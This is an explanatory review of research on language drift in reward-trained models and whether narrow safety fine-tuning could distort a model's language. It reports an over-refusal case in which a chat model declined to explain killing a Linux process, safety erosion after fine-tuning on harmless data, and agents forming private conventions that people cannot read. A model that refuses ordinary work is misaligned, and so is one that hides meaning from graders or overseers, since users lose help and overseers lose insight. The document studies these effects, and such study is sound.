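# Language drift and narrow safety fine-tuning

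## What are language drift and narrow safety fine-tuning?

Language drift is the movement of a trained model's language away from the human language it first learned. Researchers first measured it in small neural networks that talked to each other to complete a task, such as picking the right picture out of a pair. Training rewarded the networks for finishing the task, and their English gradually lost its grammar or its words changed meaning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) describe a similar problem in current large language models, whose reasoning text can be ungrammatical, full of private vocabulary and occasionally illegible. Milder cases are familiar enough that someone has built a tool to translate the house style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. For example, it turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only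 owners can merge."

Narrow safety fine-tuning trains a model further on a small range of data or rewards meant to make it safer, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. It also changes a model that already has a working language. It is an open question whether it can damage that language the way task rewards damaged the language of the small networks.

### How a language model learns

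A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, writes this as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

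The model answers a question by treating it as the start of a text (the prompt) and continuing that text one token at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities. The same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, produce these probabilities for every prompt, so an update aimed at one kind of prompt can also change the model's replies to quite different prompts.

The model learns its language in a first, very long round of training on human text. Two methods then shape it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability of every token in them, including tokens unrelated to what the examples are meant to teach.

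Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example text. The model writes several outputs, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) highlights two differences from SFT: the model trains on text it wrote itself, and training lowers the probability of bad outputs. The score can measure almost anything, such as whether a partner picked the right picture or whether a sum was correct. In RL from human feedback, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer.

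### What makes safety fine-tuning narrow

The simplest material for safety training is a set of refusal examples. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a set that pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and a direct refusal. They trained on 1,000 of these examples, making five passes through the set. A developer can also use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the safer one marked, and train the model to favour the safer one.

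The third kind of material is a reward from a safety grader. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that OpenAI developed. The researchers broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, uses judgmental language, or does not follow logically from the conversation. A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true of a given reply. The researchers calculated the reward as a weighted sum of features built from these estimates, and added it to a separate helpfulness score. They used about 6,700 conversations as safety prompts, including harmless requests close to the boundary, so that the model would also learn when to comply.

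Safety fine-tuning can be narrow in its prompts, replies or score. Mu and colleagues covered four topics (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and their ideal "hard refusal" was little more than an apology and a statement of inability. They also scored helpfulness, which made the training objective broader than the refusal rules alone. Huang and colleagues' refusal set had nothing similar to balance it.

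OpenAI broadened the training target again for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes SFT followed by RL in which the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.2 earns only 0.2, so a bare refusal is a poor strategy when a safe and useful answer exists. Safety fine-tuning can therefore be more or less narrow, and a result from training on 1,000 near-identical refusals can't be assumed to hold for GPT-5's training.

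The best-known side effect is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain words common in harmful ones. Lambert gives the example of a user who asked how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. The chat model declined to explain how to harm or "destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert cautions against blaming the training method for such failures, since the developers' guidelines for choosing data and the deployed model's standing instructions also shaped them. Although the refusal looks like damage to the word's meaning, the example cannot show that safety training changed how the model handles "kill", because it includes no comparison with the same model before that training.

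### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose that a reply to some prompt can open in only two ways, "Sure" or "Sorry". The reference model, a saved earlier copy, uses each half the time. After safety training the model opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time. With the trained model first, the divergence is

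$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64,$$

and with the reference model first it is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

The two values differ because each is an average over the first distribution's outcomes. The trained model hardly ever opens with "Sure", so the drop in that word's probability barely affects the average over the trained model's outcomes. If training removed "Sure" altogether, the first value would rise only to 0.69, while the second would become infinite.

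The KL penalty common in RL, a training term that discourages the model from differing from the reference model, puts the trained model first. A model can therefore drop a way of speaking entirely and incur only a modest penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues put the earlier model first when they use KL to predict what a model will forget.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a KL divergence, averaged over prompts, with human language as the first argument and the model as the second. Nobody can compute the full distribution of human language, so their proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. In experiments, a reference model can stand in for it. The result is still a single number, so a model that has picked up a new greeting might score the same as one that has begun to confuse "safe" with "legal", although only the second has lost any meaning.

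### Forgetting and three kinds of drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it by training a model on a new task, such as chemistry questions, and checking how far its scores fell on unrelated tests.

Several researchers treat language drift as a case of forgetting. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained an image-captioning model further with rewards from a picture-guessing game, and attribute the drift they saw to the model losing its core knowledge of language. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, similarly argue that a model has to keep its language while learning to use it for a task, and that rewarding only the task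 does not encourage this. But a model can also forget without its language drifting, for example if it forgets chemistry but still writes accurate English about everything else.

Lazaridou and colleagues also divided drift into the three types that are now standard: structural, semantic and pragmatic. In a simple example, a model must describe one of two pictures so that a partner can pick it out. Both show a kettle on a stove, but the kettle is red in the target and blue in the other. A person would say, "The red kettle is on the stove."

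Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency, as in "Kettle red red on stove on." The partner may still choose correctly because the message still contains "red".

In semantic drift, words or sentences no longer match what they literally describe. For example, a model might output the grammatical sentence "The red kettle is on the roof" when it has learned to use "roof" to mean "stove".

Pragmatic drift leaves text that is fluent and literally true, but the model's partner reads it differently from a human: "The kettle is on the stove." This is true of both pictures, so a human has to guess. A partner that trained alongside the model picks the red kettle every time, because the two have settled on a private convention. (Lu and colleagues list a "functional drift" in this place, where the words lead to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then makes another.)

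Different kinds of language drift need different tests. Bad grammar is visible in the text alone. To find a wrong word, a tester has to check the text against the thing it describes. A private convention between two partners shows only when someone else tries to use their messages. In safety training, the grader takes the partner's place, so a test that relies on the same grader would miss any convention the model had formed with it.

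### Damage by safety training, and damage to it

Safety training can damage a model's language. In safety erosion, the order is reversed, and later training on other data weakens safe behaviour that the model learned earlier. Huang and colleagues' experiment includes both orders in one sequence. They took an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, and a version of it that others had trained to reason at length. They then gave the reasoning version safety training, using either their direct refusals or SafeChain, a set of safety examples with long reasoning.

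| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The rise in harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% is safety erosion. The fall in accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5% is a loss of ability caused by safety training, which Huang and colleagues named the safety tax. Neither column measures language. The refusal examples all contained the same short reasoning, so the model may simply have learned to reason briefly, without any change in what its words mean.

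*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. A claim about language drift from safety training requires the same comparison, but with a measure of language instead of reasoning.

Most of the recent evidence concerns erosion, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Routing Breaks* why it is risky to apply that evidence elsewhere. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. They argue that refusal depends on a small number of directions in the last layers of the network, which turn the model's internal recognition of harm into a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this step but leaves the recognition intact. In support,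 they report that a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the rate of unsafe answers without retraining.

If that account is right, safety is fragile for a reason that may not apply to language. Models use word meanings in nearly every text they write, and there is little reason to expect those meanings to depend on such a thin pathway. We therefore can't predict how much language a model would lose to safety training from a large loss of safety after 100 examples. The modest fall in science accuracy isn't reassuring either, because it followed training on varied, ordinary instructions, and training on near-identical refusals might do more harm. We also can't assume that a remedy for lost safety would protect language. A method that keeps a model refusing only has to protect a few opening words on a certain class of prompts, which is a much smaller job than protecting what all its other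 words mean.

The two kinds of damage can also look alike in the data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small chat models on several harmless tasks, including multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some of the models trained on the restricted formats answered with a single character. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe even though they contained no harmful information. Anyone relying only on the classifier's verdicts would have concluded that fine-tuning had eroded these models' safety, when it had instead damaged their ability to reply coherently.

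### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that a safety objective scores only part of what language does, so the rest can change unnoticed. Under Mu and colleagues' rules, for example, a reply can apologise briefly, refuse clearly, avoid judgmental language and follow from the conversation, and still give a false reason for refusing. In Yuan and colleagues' RL stage, both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response. The model's earlier reasoning receives no score of its own, although the preceding SFT stage supplies examples of it.

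Leaving some language unscored allows it to change but doesn't explain why it would. The obvious candidate is the shared weights, since an update that makes refusals more likely also affects other text. Ordinary forgetting works the same way, so this explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to safety objectives. A fair test would compare safety fine-tuning with an equal amount of equally repetitive training on a harmless subject. If both did the same damage to meaning, the cause would be the narrowness of the training rather than its safety content.

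The hypothesis also predicts that losses will appear in qualities the objective leaves out, such as the truth of a stated reason or the ordinary sense of a word in a harmless request. These losses should shrink when developers add a score for the missing quality. Over-refusal alone would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the objective scores refusal directly.

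## How far does language drift when only task success is rewarded?

An early case of language drift came from a bargaining task at Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) showed two agents the same set of books, hats and balls and had them negotiate in English over how to divide them. Each agent had private point values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The agents were small neural networks, first trained to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised on each other, using reinforcement learning that rewarded them for the points they won.

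When the researchers updated both agents during this practice, the dialogue moved away from human language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reproduced a sample in which one agent wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". Some newspapers had treated the exchange as an invented language and a cause for alarm, while The Register thought it was hardly language at all. Facebook's blog post about the research, *Deal or no deal*, had itself said the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". The sample doesn't show whether the repetitions meant anything to the other agent, and Lewis and colleagues did not report how far the language had drifted.

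As safeguards, Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed while the other learned, and updated the learning agent on human dialogues after every four RL updates. Even so, the trained agent became slightly worse at predicting what people would write. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing its words had one clear fault. It would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated the people it bargained with.

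A negotiator can reasonably say many different things at any point, so there is no single correct sentence to compare its message with. Measuring drift properly required a different task.

### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used translation, where every message has a known meaning. Agent A translates French into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. Each agent had already learned its half of the job from transcripts of TED talks. For the game, the researchers switched to Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs that each have a caption in English, French and German. A round of training works like this:

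1. Agent A reads a French caption and writes an English message.
2. Agent B reads the message, without the French, and assigns a probability to the correct German caption.
3. Agent A receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. RL makes messages that earned more than expected more likely, and the others less likely.
4. Agent B trains on the correct German caption by SFT, with A's message as its input.

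In symbols, A's reward is

$$R = \ln p_B(\text{German caption} \mid \text{A's message}).$$

Neither agent sees the correct English caption, which the researchers used only to evaluate A's messages. If A began to write "roof" instead of "stove", step 4 would soon teach B to translate "roof" as *Herd*, the German for stove, and A's reward would recover.

A's training also included a bonus for varied word choices, a common way to make an RL system explore, so German was not quite the only influence on its English. The researchers capped each English message at the length of the French sentence because A otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

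### How BLEU scores a translation

Lee and colleagues graded both the English and the German with BLEU, a standard score that counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human translation, $p_2$ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human translation. The factor $B$ is 1, or smaller if the output is too short.

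Suppose the human caption is "a child sitting on a rock formation" and the output is "a kid sitting on a rock formation". Six of the seven words match, along with four of the six pairs of adjacent words, three of the five triples and two of the four quadruples. The score is about 64. It would be the same if the output had "punk" instead of "kid".

Researchers normally pool these counts over a whole test set. A good translation can score far below 100 because it uses different words from the human one. A falling score also doesn't show whether the agent's output has become ungrammatical, changed in meaning or merely switched to synonyms.

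### What the German reward did to the English

Lee and colleagues trained the agents in several ways. The figures below are BLEU scores, averaged over three runs wherever A was learning.

| Training | English (A's messages) | German (B's translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| A frozen, only B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and image-grounding rewards | 14.20 | 26.23 |
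| Task and language-model rewards | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by about 15, more than half its value. Most of the German improvement didn't depend on the change in English. Training B with A frozen raised the German score by 6 points, presumably because B had been trained on talks and had to adapt to captions. Training A as well added only 2 more points.

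The agents also translated better when the researchers kept A's messages closer to English. The task reward had therefore led the agents to a language that was worse than one closer to English, both for people and for the task.

Some of the damage was structural. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. A left out the word "man", but B still produced *Mann* in German.

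Semantic drift also occurred. In one run, A used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on this meaning during the game. B translated "a punk sitting" as a child sitting, and the German score did not reveal the drift.

### What the added rewards restored

The language-model reward pays A for writing plausible English. The researchers trained a separate language model on ordinary text and added the log-probability it gave to A's message:

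$$R_{LM} = \ln p_B(\text{German caption} \mid \text{A's message}) + \beta \ln p_{LM}(\text{A's message}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. With a language model that had learned from WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63.

This term constrains the form of a message but not its meaning, because the language model has no access to the French. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence "democracy is a political system" would still score well under the language model.

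The image-grounding reward uses a model that matches captions to photographs to check the meaning of A's message. A earns more when the message fits the photograph that goes with the French caption. On its own, this reward raised the English BLEU score only to 14.20. A jumble of the right nouns might match a photograph well, but BLEU also depends on word order and grammar. Adding the image-grounding reward to the language-model reward raised the score from 21.63 to 23.65.

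Lee and colleagues found support for this division of labour by counting how often A used the same words as a human translation of the talks, for each part of speech.

| Share of human translators' words that A also used | Task reward only | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
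| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The language model restored many of the small grammatical words but barely helped with nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives worse. Grounding improved all three. Lee and colleagues give no comparable figures for A before the game, so we can't tell how much of each kind of word the task reward had removed.

The 2-point gain from grounding is fairly small next to the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.91 points for the two conditions. The researchers found a statistically significant difference, but they tested sentences from a single run of each kind, which is little evidence of how a new run would turn out. It is more reassuring that grounding also helped by a little over 1 point with each of the three other language models they tried.

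The language model's training text mattered at least as much. A language model trained on photograph captions raised the English BLEU score to 25.05 without any grounding, higher than Wikipedia text and grounding together. Since A was first trained on talks but tested on captions, part of that gain probably came from learning to write like a caption. A higher BLEU score in this game therefore doesn't always mean that A kept more of its original English.

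### Replications with different amounts of drift

Lu and colleagues repeated the game the following year, replacing RL with a method that passes B's error signal back through the English words to A. They reported results with and without a cap on message length.

In 2022, *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues) reran the game with RL and found much less drift. The table gives all the results for training on task success alone.

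| Experiment | English before | English after | German before | German after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, with length cap | 27.18 | 12.38 | 16.30 | 24.51 |
| Lu and colleagues, no length cap | 29.39 | 14.5 | 15.68 | 27.11 |
| Lu and colleagues, with length cap | 29.39 | 23.41 | 15.68 | 26.94 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 32.6 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 30.3 |

In Lu and colleagues' version, the length cap cut the loss of English from about 15 points to 6, while the German hardly changed. (Their main text gives the uncapped loss as 10.2 points, which doesn't match the scores in their appendix.) But the cap can't explain the gap between studies, because Lee and colleagues used one too and still saw a 15-point loss.

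Lu and colleagues also measured the drift without BLEU. They had a program pick the right photograph out of 20 using only A's message. Its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.7% after uncapped training, and to 18.9% with the cap. The cap did much less for fluency, as a separate language model assigned the messages far lower probability than before, with or without the cap.

Human judges also found the uncapped messages worse than the original agent's. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. The judges preferred the original agent's version to the drifted one 84% of the time when they saw only the English, and 75% of the time when they could also see the French and so judge the meaning. The drop in BLEU therefore reflected worse translations, not just different wording.

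Noukhovitch and colleagues accept that drift happens but argue that earlier work overstated it. Their agent A lost only 2.6 points in English, and its German improved more than in either earlier study. They ran each experiment five times. They found a similar pattern with transformers, the type of network behind current chat models, and with the older type used in their main experiments.

### Does the receiving agent still understand English?

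The usual test for drift in this game grades only what A writes. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that for some systems, such as one that books flights, understanding what people write matters more. They therefore gave agent B the human English captions instead of A's messages and scored its German output. They call a drop in this score receiver drift.

B showed almost no drift with any training method. After training with the task reward alone, B translated human English better than it did when A was frozen. B had learned to handle A's altered messages without losing the ability to understand normal ones.

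This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. A's English had changed by only 2.6 points, so B had read nearly ordinary English throughout the game. A partner that trained on thousands of messages with "punk" for "child" might do worse. A and B were also separate networks, whereas a chat model reads and writes with the same weights. The result is a reason to test understanding and writing separately in chat models, but it doesn't show that a chat model's understanding would survive language drift.

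Noukhovitch and colleagues also prevented the drift in A's writing by adding a KL penalty whose reference model was a moving average of A's own weights. Because this average gradually follows A, the penalty discourages sudden changes without tying A permanently to its original English. A's English score stayed at 32.6, and the German reached 29.8, half a point below the result without the penalty.

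They describe language drift as a problem of noisy optimisation, and this result fits that description. If the German reward had been steadily pushing A towards a better private code, a reference model that moved with A should only have delayed the change. Slowing A down seems to have been enough, at least for the length of their experiment. Later experiments compared other remedies on the same game.

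### Why the results differ

Better preparation is one possible cause. Before the game, Noukhovitch and colleagues' agent A scored 38.5 on a standard test of French-to-English translation, compared with 34.1 for Lee and colleagues' agent and 32.2 for Lu and colleagues'. The replication attributes its higher starting scores in the game to better pretraining and preprocessing. An agent that starts with better English might also drift less, but the three studies don't consistently show this. Lu and colleagues' agent was the weakest at the start, yet with the length cap it lost much less English than Lee and colleagues' agent did.

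The replication's appendix lists some differences in the code. Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict A's reward at each word, and used its predictions to judge whether a message had done better than expected. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a running average of past rewards instead. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they didn't limit the size of each update, and they prepared the captions in a slightly different order.

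The later study also used different software to calculate BLEU, and it warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, so comparing 30.0 with 12.38 is risky. The change of software is less likely to explain why one agent lost 2.6 points and another lost 14.8, because it would affect the scores both before and after training.

Noukhovitch and colleagues favour another explanation, that the earlier researchers trained for too long. They argue that the German score levels off while the English keeps getting worse, so the extra training mostly adds drift. They judged their own methods by the sum of the English and German scores and chose learning rates so that this sum would peak near the end of training.

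This explanation has problems. Lee and colleagues stopped training according to the German score, not after a fixed time, and Lu and colleagues reported the point at which the German was best. Such a rule could still allow a lot of damage to the English for a tiny gain in German, so the stopping point may well have contributed. But Lee and colleagues report that A's messages became un-English quickly, which is hard to attribute to a few unnecessary updates at the end.

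The new rule also changes what the experiment measures. Calculating the sum requires the correct English captions, which the game was supposed to keep out of training. The researchers didn't reward A for matching those captions, but they did use them to choose the training settings. This is sensible if the goal is a useful translator, but it makes the experiment less suitable for finding out what happens when nobody pays attention to the English.

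The replication did not vary these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference remains unknown. The effects of the remedies also depended on the setup. Seeded iterated learning fully preserved the English in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but in the replication it left the English worse than the task reward alone did, even after the two groups had worked together for months.

### What the small models establish

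All three groups found that A's English got worse when they trained A only for success in German. This happened with two training methods and more than one type of network, and in the worst cases human judges could easily see the damage. Lee and colleagues' "punk" example shows that a word can acquire a false meaning when the task reward doesn't penalise it. I am much less confident about the size of the effect, which ranged from 2.6 to about 15 BLEU points in nominally the same game.

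The size of the drift also varied in recent work on much larger models. Sullivan and Koller found that rewarding only correct answers made the reasoning of small Llama and Gemma models harder to follow than SFT did, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

None of these experiments involved safety training or safety erosion, and the translation game differs from safety training in a way that probably encourages drift. Agent B keeps adapting to whatever A writes, so A soon loses no reward for using a word with the wrong meaning. A safety grader usually stays fixed while the model trains, like the frozen partner that Lewis and colleagues used to keep their negotiators speaking English. A fixed grader can't learn that "punk" means "child", but the model can still change any part of its language that the grader doesn't check.

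## Can text stay fluent while its meaning changes?

Lee and colleagues could detect "punk" being used to mean "child" because they had a human translation of every message. Comparing messages with translations can miss pragmatic drift, so Lazaridou and colleagues looked for it by showing agents' messages to people. Their agents earned rewards in a guessing game, so the results are not about safety training or safety erosion.

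### The picture game

The speaker, a small neural network, gets two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, the target. The listener, a second network, gets the same scenes and the description, and has to pick the target. Both earn 1 point if the choice is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. The scenes come from a set of 10,000 synthetic pictures, many of which show two characters called Mike and Jenny. People wrote about six captions for each picture.

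The researchers built an easy test and a difficult one, each with 1,000 pairs of pictures. In the difficult test, the two pictures in each pair are similar. All the results below come from that test, where guessing would be right half the time.

People first played both roles, with the speaker limited to the target's existing captions. When the speaker could not see the other picture and chose a caption at random, the listener succeeded 81% of the time. When the speaker saw both pictures, success rose to 97%. A caption in correct English therefore did not work reliably, but the target usually had at least one caption that did.

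Each artificial speaker then faced up to three kinds of listener:

- The joint listener trained alongside the speaker and adapted to its messages.
- The fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions, chosen because they shared few words with the captions of the other picture. It did not change afterwards.
- Human listeners made 400 choices for each speaker. The researchers mixed messages from several speakers in each session, so that people could not get used to the habits of one.

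### Speakers that rewrite and speakers that choose

Most of the speakers started as an image captioner, a network trained by SFT to describe a single picture. Reward fine-tuning then used RL to adjust the captioner's weights. Another version trained on captions and rewards together. For comparison, one speaker never learned English and invented a code from 100 arbitrary symbols.

Lazaridou and colleagues' own remedy was to leave the captioner alone. Their rerankers draw 20 candidate captions from a frozen captioner, and the reward only trains a separate component that chooses among them. The most successful version, the noisy-channel reranker, scores each candidate sentence $s$ as

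$$p(\text{target} \mid s, \text{both pictures}) \times p(s \mid \text{target picture}).$$

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the sentence. The second is the probability the captioner assigns to the sentence. Suppose Jenny wears a hat in both pictures, but the hat is funny only in the target. "Jenny is wearing a hat" might have a captioner probability of 0.5 and a 0.5 chance of success, for a score of 0.25. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" might have a lower probability of 0.3 but a 0.9 chance of success, for a score of 0.27, so the speaker would choose it.

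A second design, the product-of-experts reranker, combines the two pictures into one representation and scores each sentence against it. It can also use the captioner's probability.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioner without reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
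| Captions and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same, with more weight on captions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with captioner's probability | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Partners communicated almost perfectly with the invented code, but it was useless to people. Reward fine-tuning had a similar but milder effect. The fine-tuned captioner scored 5 points higher than the original with the joint listener, but 16 points lower with people. Adding a KL penalty reduced the loss with people to 9 points, but it also removed most of the gain with the joint listener.

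People understood the noisy-channel reranker's descriptions best, partly because it had more information. The rerankers could compare both pictures, while the fine-tuned captioner saw only the target and had to learn from rewards which kinds of description tended to work. The reranker's frozen captioner therefore explains only part of its advantage.

Even with the captioner frozen, the product-of-experts rerankers did 11 to 13 points better with their joint listeners than with people. This may be because they don't compare each sentence with the two pictures separately. The noisy-channel version does, so when a sentence fits both pictures equally well, it estimates the chance of success at about one half. Lazaridou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

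Reranking also needs good candidates, so the researchers expected it to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might have little to do with the task.

### What the drift measures detect

Lazaridou and colleagues' measure of structural drift works like Lee and colleagues' language-model reward. It is the log-probability of the whole message under a language model without access to the pictures. It detects broken English, such as the fine-tuned speaker's long message beginning "it is camping camping". It also penalises long messages, because every extra word lowers the total. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over the words.

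Neither score would penalise "the tent is in the tree", which a product-of-experts reranker produced for a scene where the tent was on the ground. To detect this kind of semantic drift, the researchers used a second language model that, unlike the first, received the target picture. It should assign a low probability to a message that doesn't fit the picture. But bad grammar also lowers the probability, so a low score does not by itself show that the meaning is wrong. The score also favours the rerankers, because their messages all come from a captioner similar to the scoring model.

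A single false message can't show that a word has acquired a new meaning. They read the tent message as a case of "tree" coming to mean "ground", but it might equally be an ordinary mistake. The captioner made mistakes even without any reward. For the same scene, it wrote that Mike was wearing a hat when Jenny was.

The other two measures resemble parts of BLEU. One counts the single words that a message shares with the human captions of the target, and the other counts the shared three-word sequences. The single-word measure misses errors in how the words relate. If the captions mention a tent and a tree, "the tent is in the tree" gets full marks. The three-word measure is stricter but, like BLEU, penalises correct descriptions that use unusual words.

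| Speaker | Fluency | Fit to picture | Word overlap | Three-word overlap | People's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
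| The same, with more weight on captions | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Product-of-experts, with captioner's probability | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The measures identify the worst speaker, but they are much less useful for comparing speakers that write reasonable English. The product-of-experts reranker in the table equals or beats the noisy-channel reranker on all four measures, yet people understood it less often, by 8 points. Giving more weight to captions made the jointly trained speaker far more fluent without making it any easier to understand.

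Lazaridou and colleagues also compared the scores of messages that people understood with the scores of messages they did not. Fluency scores differed significantly for only three of the nine speakers, and scores for how well the message fit the picture did not differ significantly for any of them.

These failures occur because all four measures ignore the second picture, so they can't detect that a description fits both. To measure pragmatic drift, the researchers therefore subtracted the human listeners' success from the joint listener's success. This is closer to the definition, but the gap also grows when people fail because a message is ungrammatical or false. Measuring pragmatic drift separately required messages that were both grammatical and true.

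### Private readings of correct captions

In this control, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent and, assuming the captions were accurate, true. The experiment used a product-of-experts reranker and varied how much of the two agents the reward could change. It first trained only the reranker, then also the speaker's vision network, and finally the vision networks of both agents.

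| Parts of the speaker and listener's vision trained | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

People did better than the joint listener when training updated only the reranker, but worse when it also updated both vision networks, even though the speaker was still choosing from the same human captions.

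One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so a human listener had to guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues did not establish what the message meant to the agents. They suggest the agents might have settled on a narrower meaning, such as "Mike has a yellow hat", or on one that no English speaker would read into the sentence, such as the target being the darker picture.

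Such a convention could develop without any plan. Suppose the caption "Mike has a hat" fits both pictures, but the hat is yellow in one and blue in the other. At first the caption gives the listener no basis for choosing, but its choices will probably lean slightly one way, say towards yellow. The caption then gets slightly more reward when the yellow hat is the target, so the speaker learns to use it more often for yellow hats and less often for blue ones. The listener trains on these rounds and leans further towards yellow. Eventually "Mike has a hat" reliably means the yellow hat, but only to these two agents. Training the vision networks gives the agents more visual details to base a convention on.

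A single correct choice is weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time. The totals are more convincing. If the researchers collected 400 human choices for each row, as in their main comparison, the gap between 0.96 and 0.88 is far too large to be chance, while the fall in human success from 0.92 to 0.88 is borderline significant. So the control gives strong evidence that the agents read more into the captions than people did, but weaker evidence that this made the captions less useful to people.

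### Does the listener have to adapt?

A new convention of this kind can form only if a listener learns it, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with rewards from the fixed listener.

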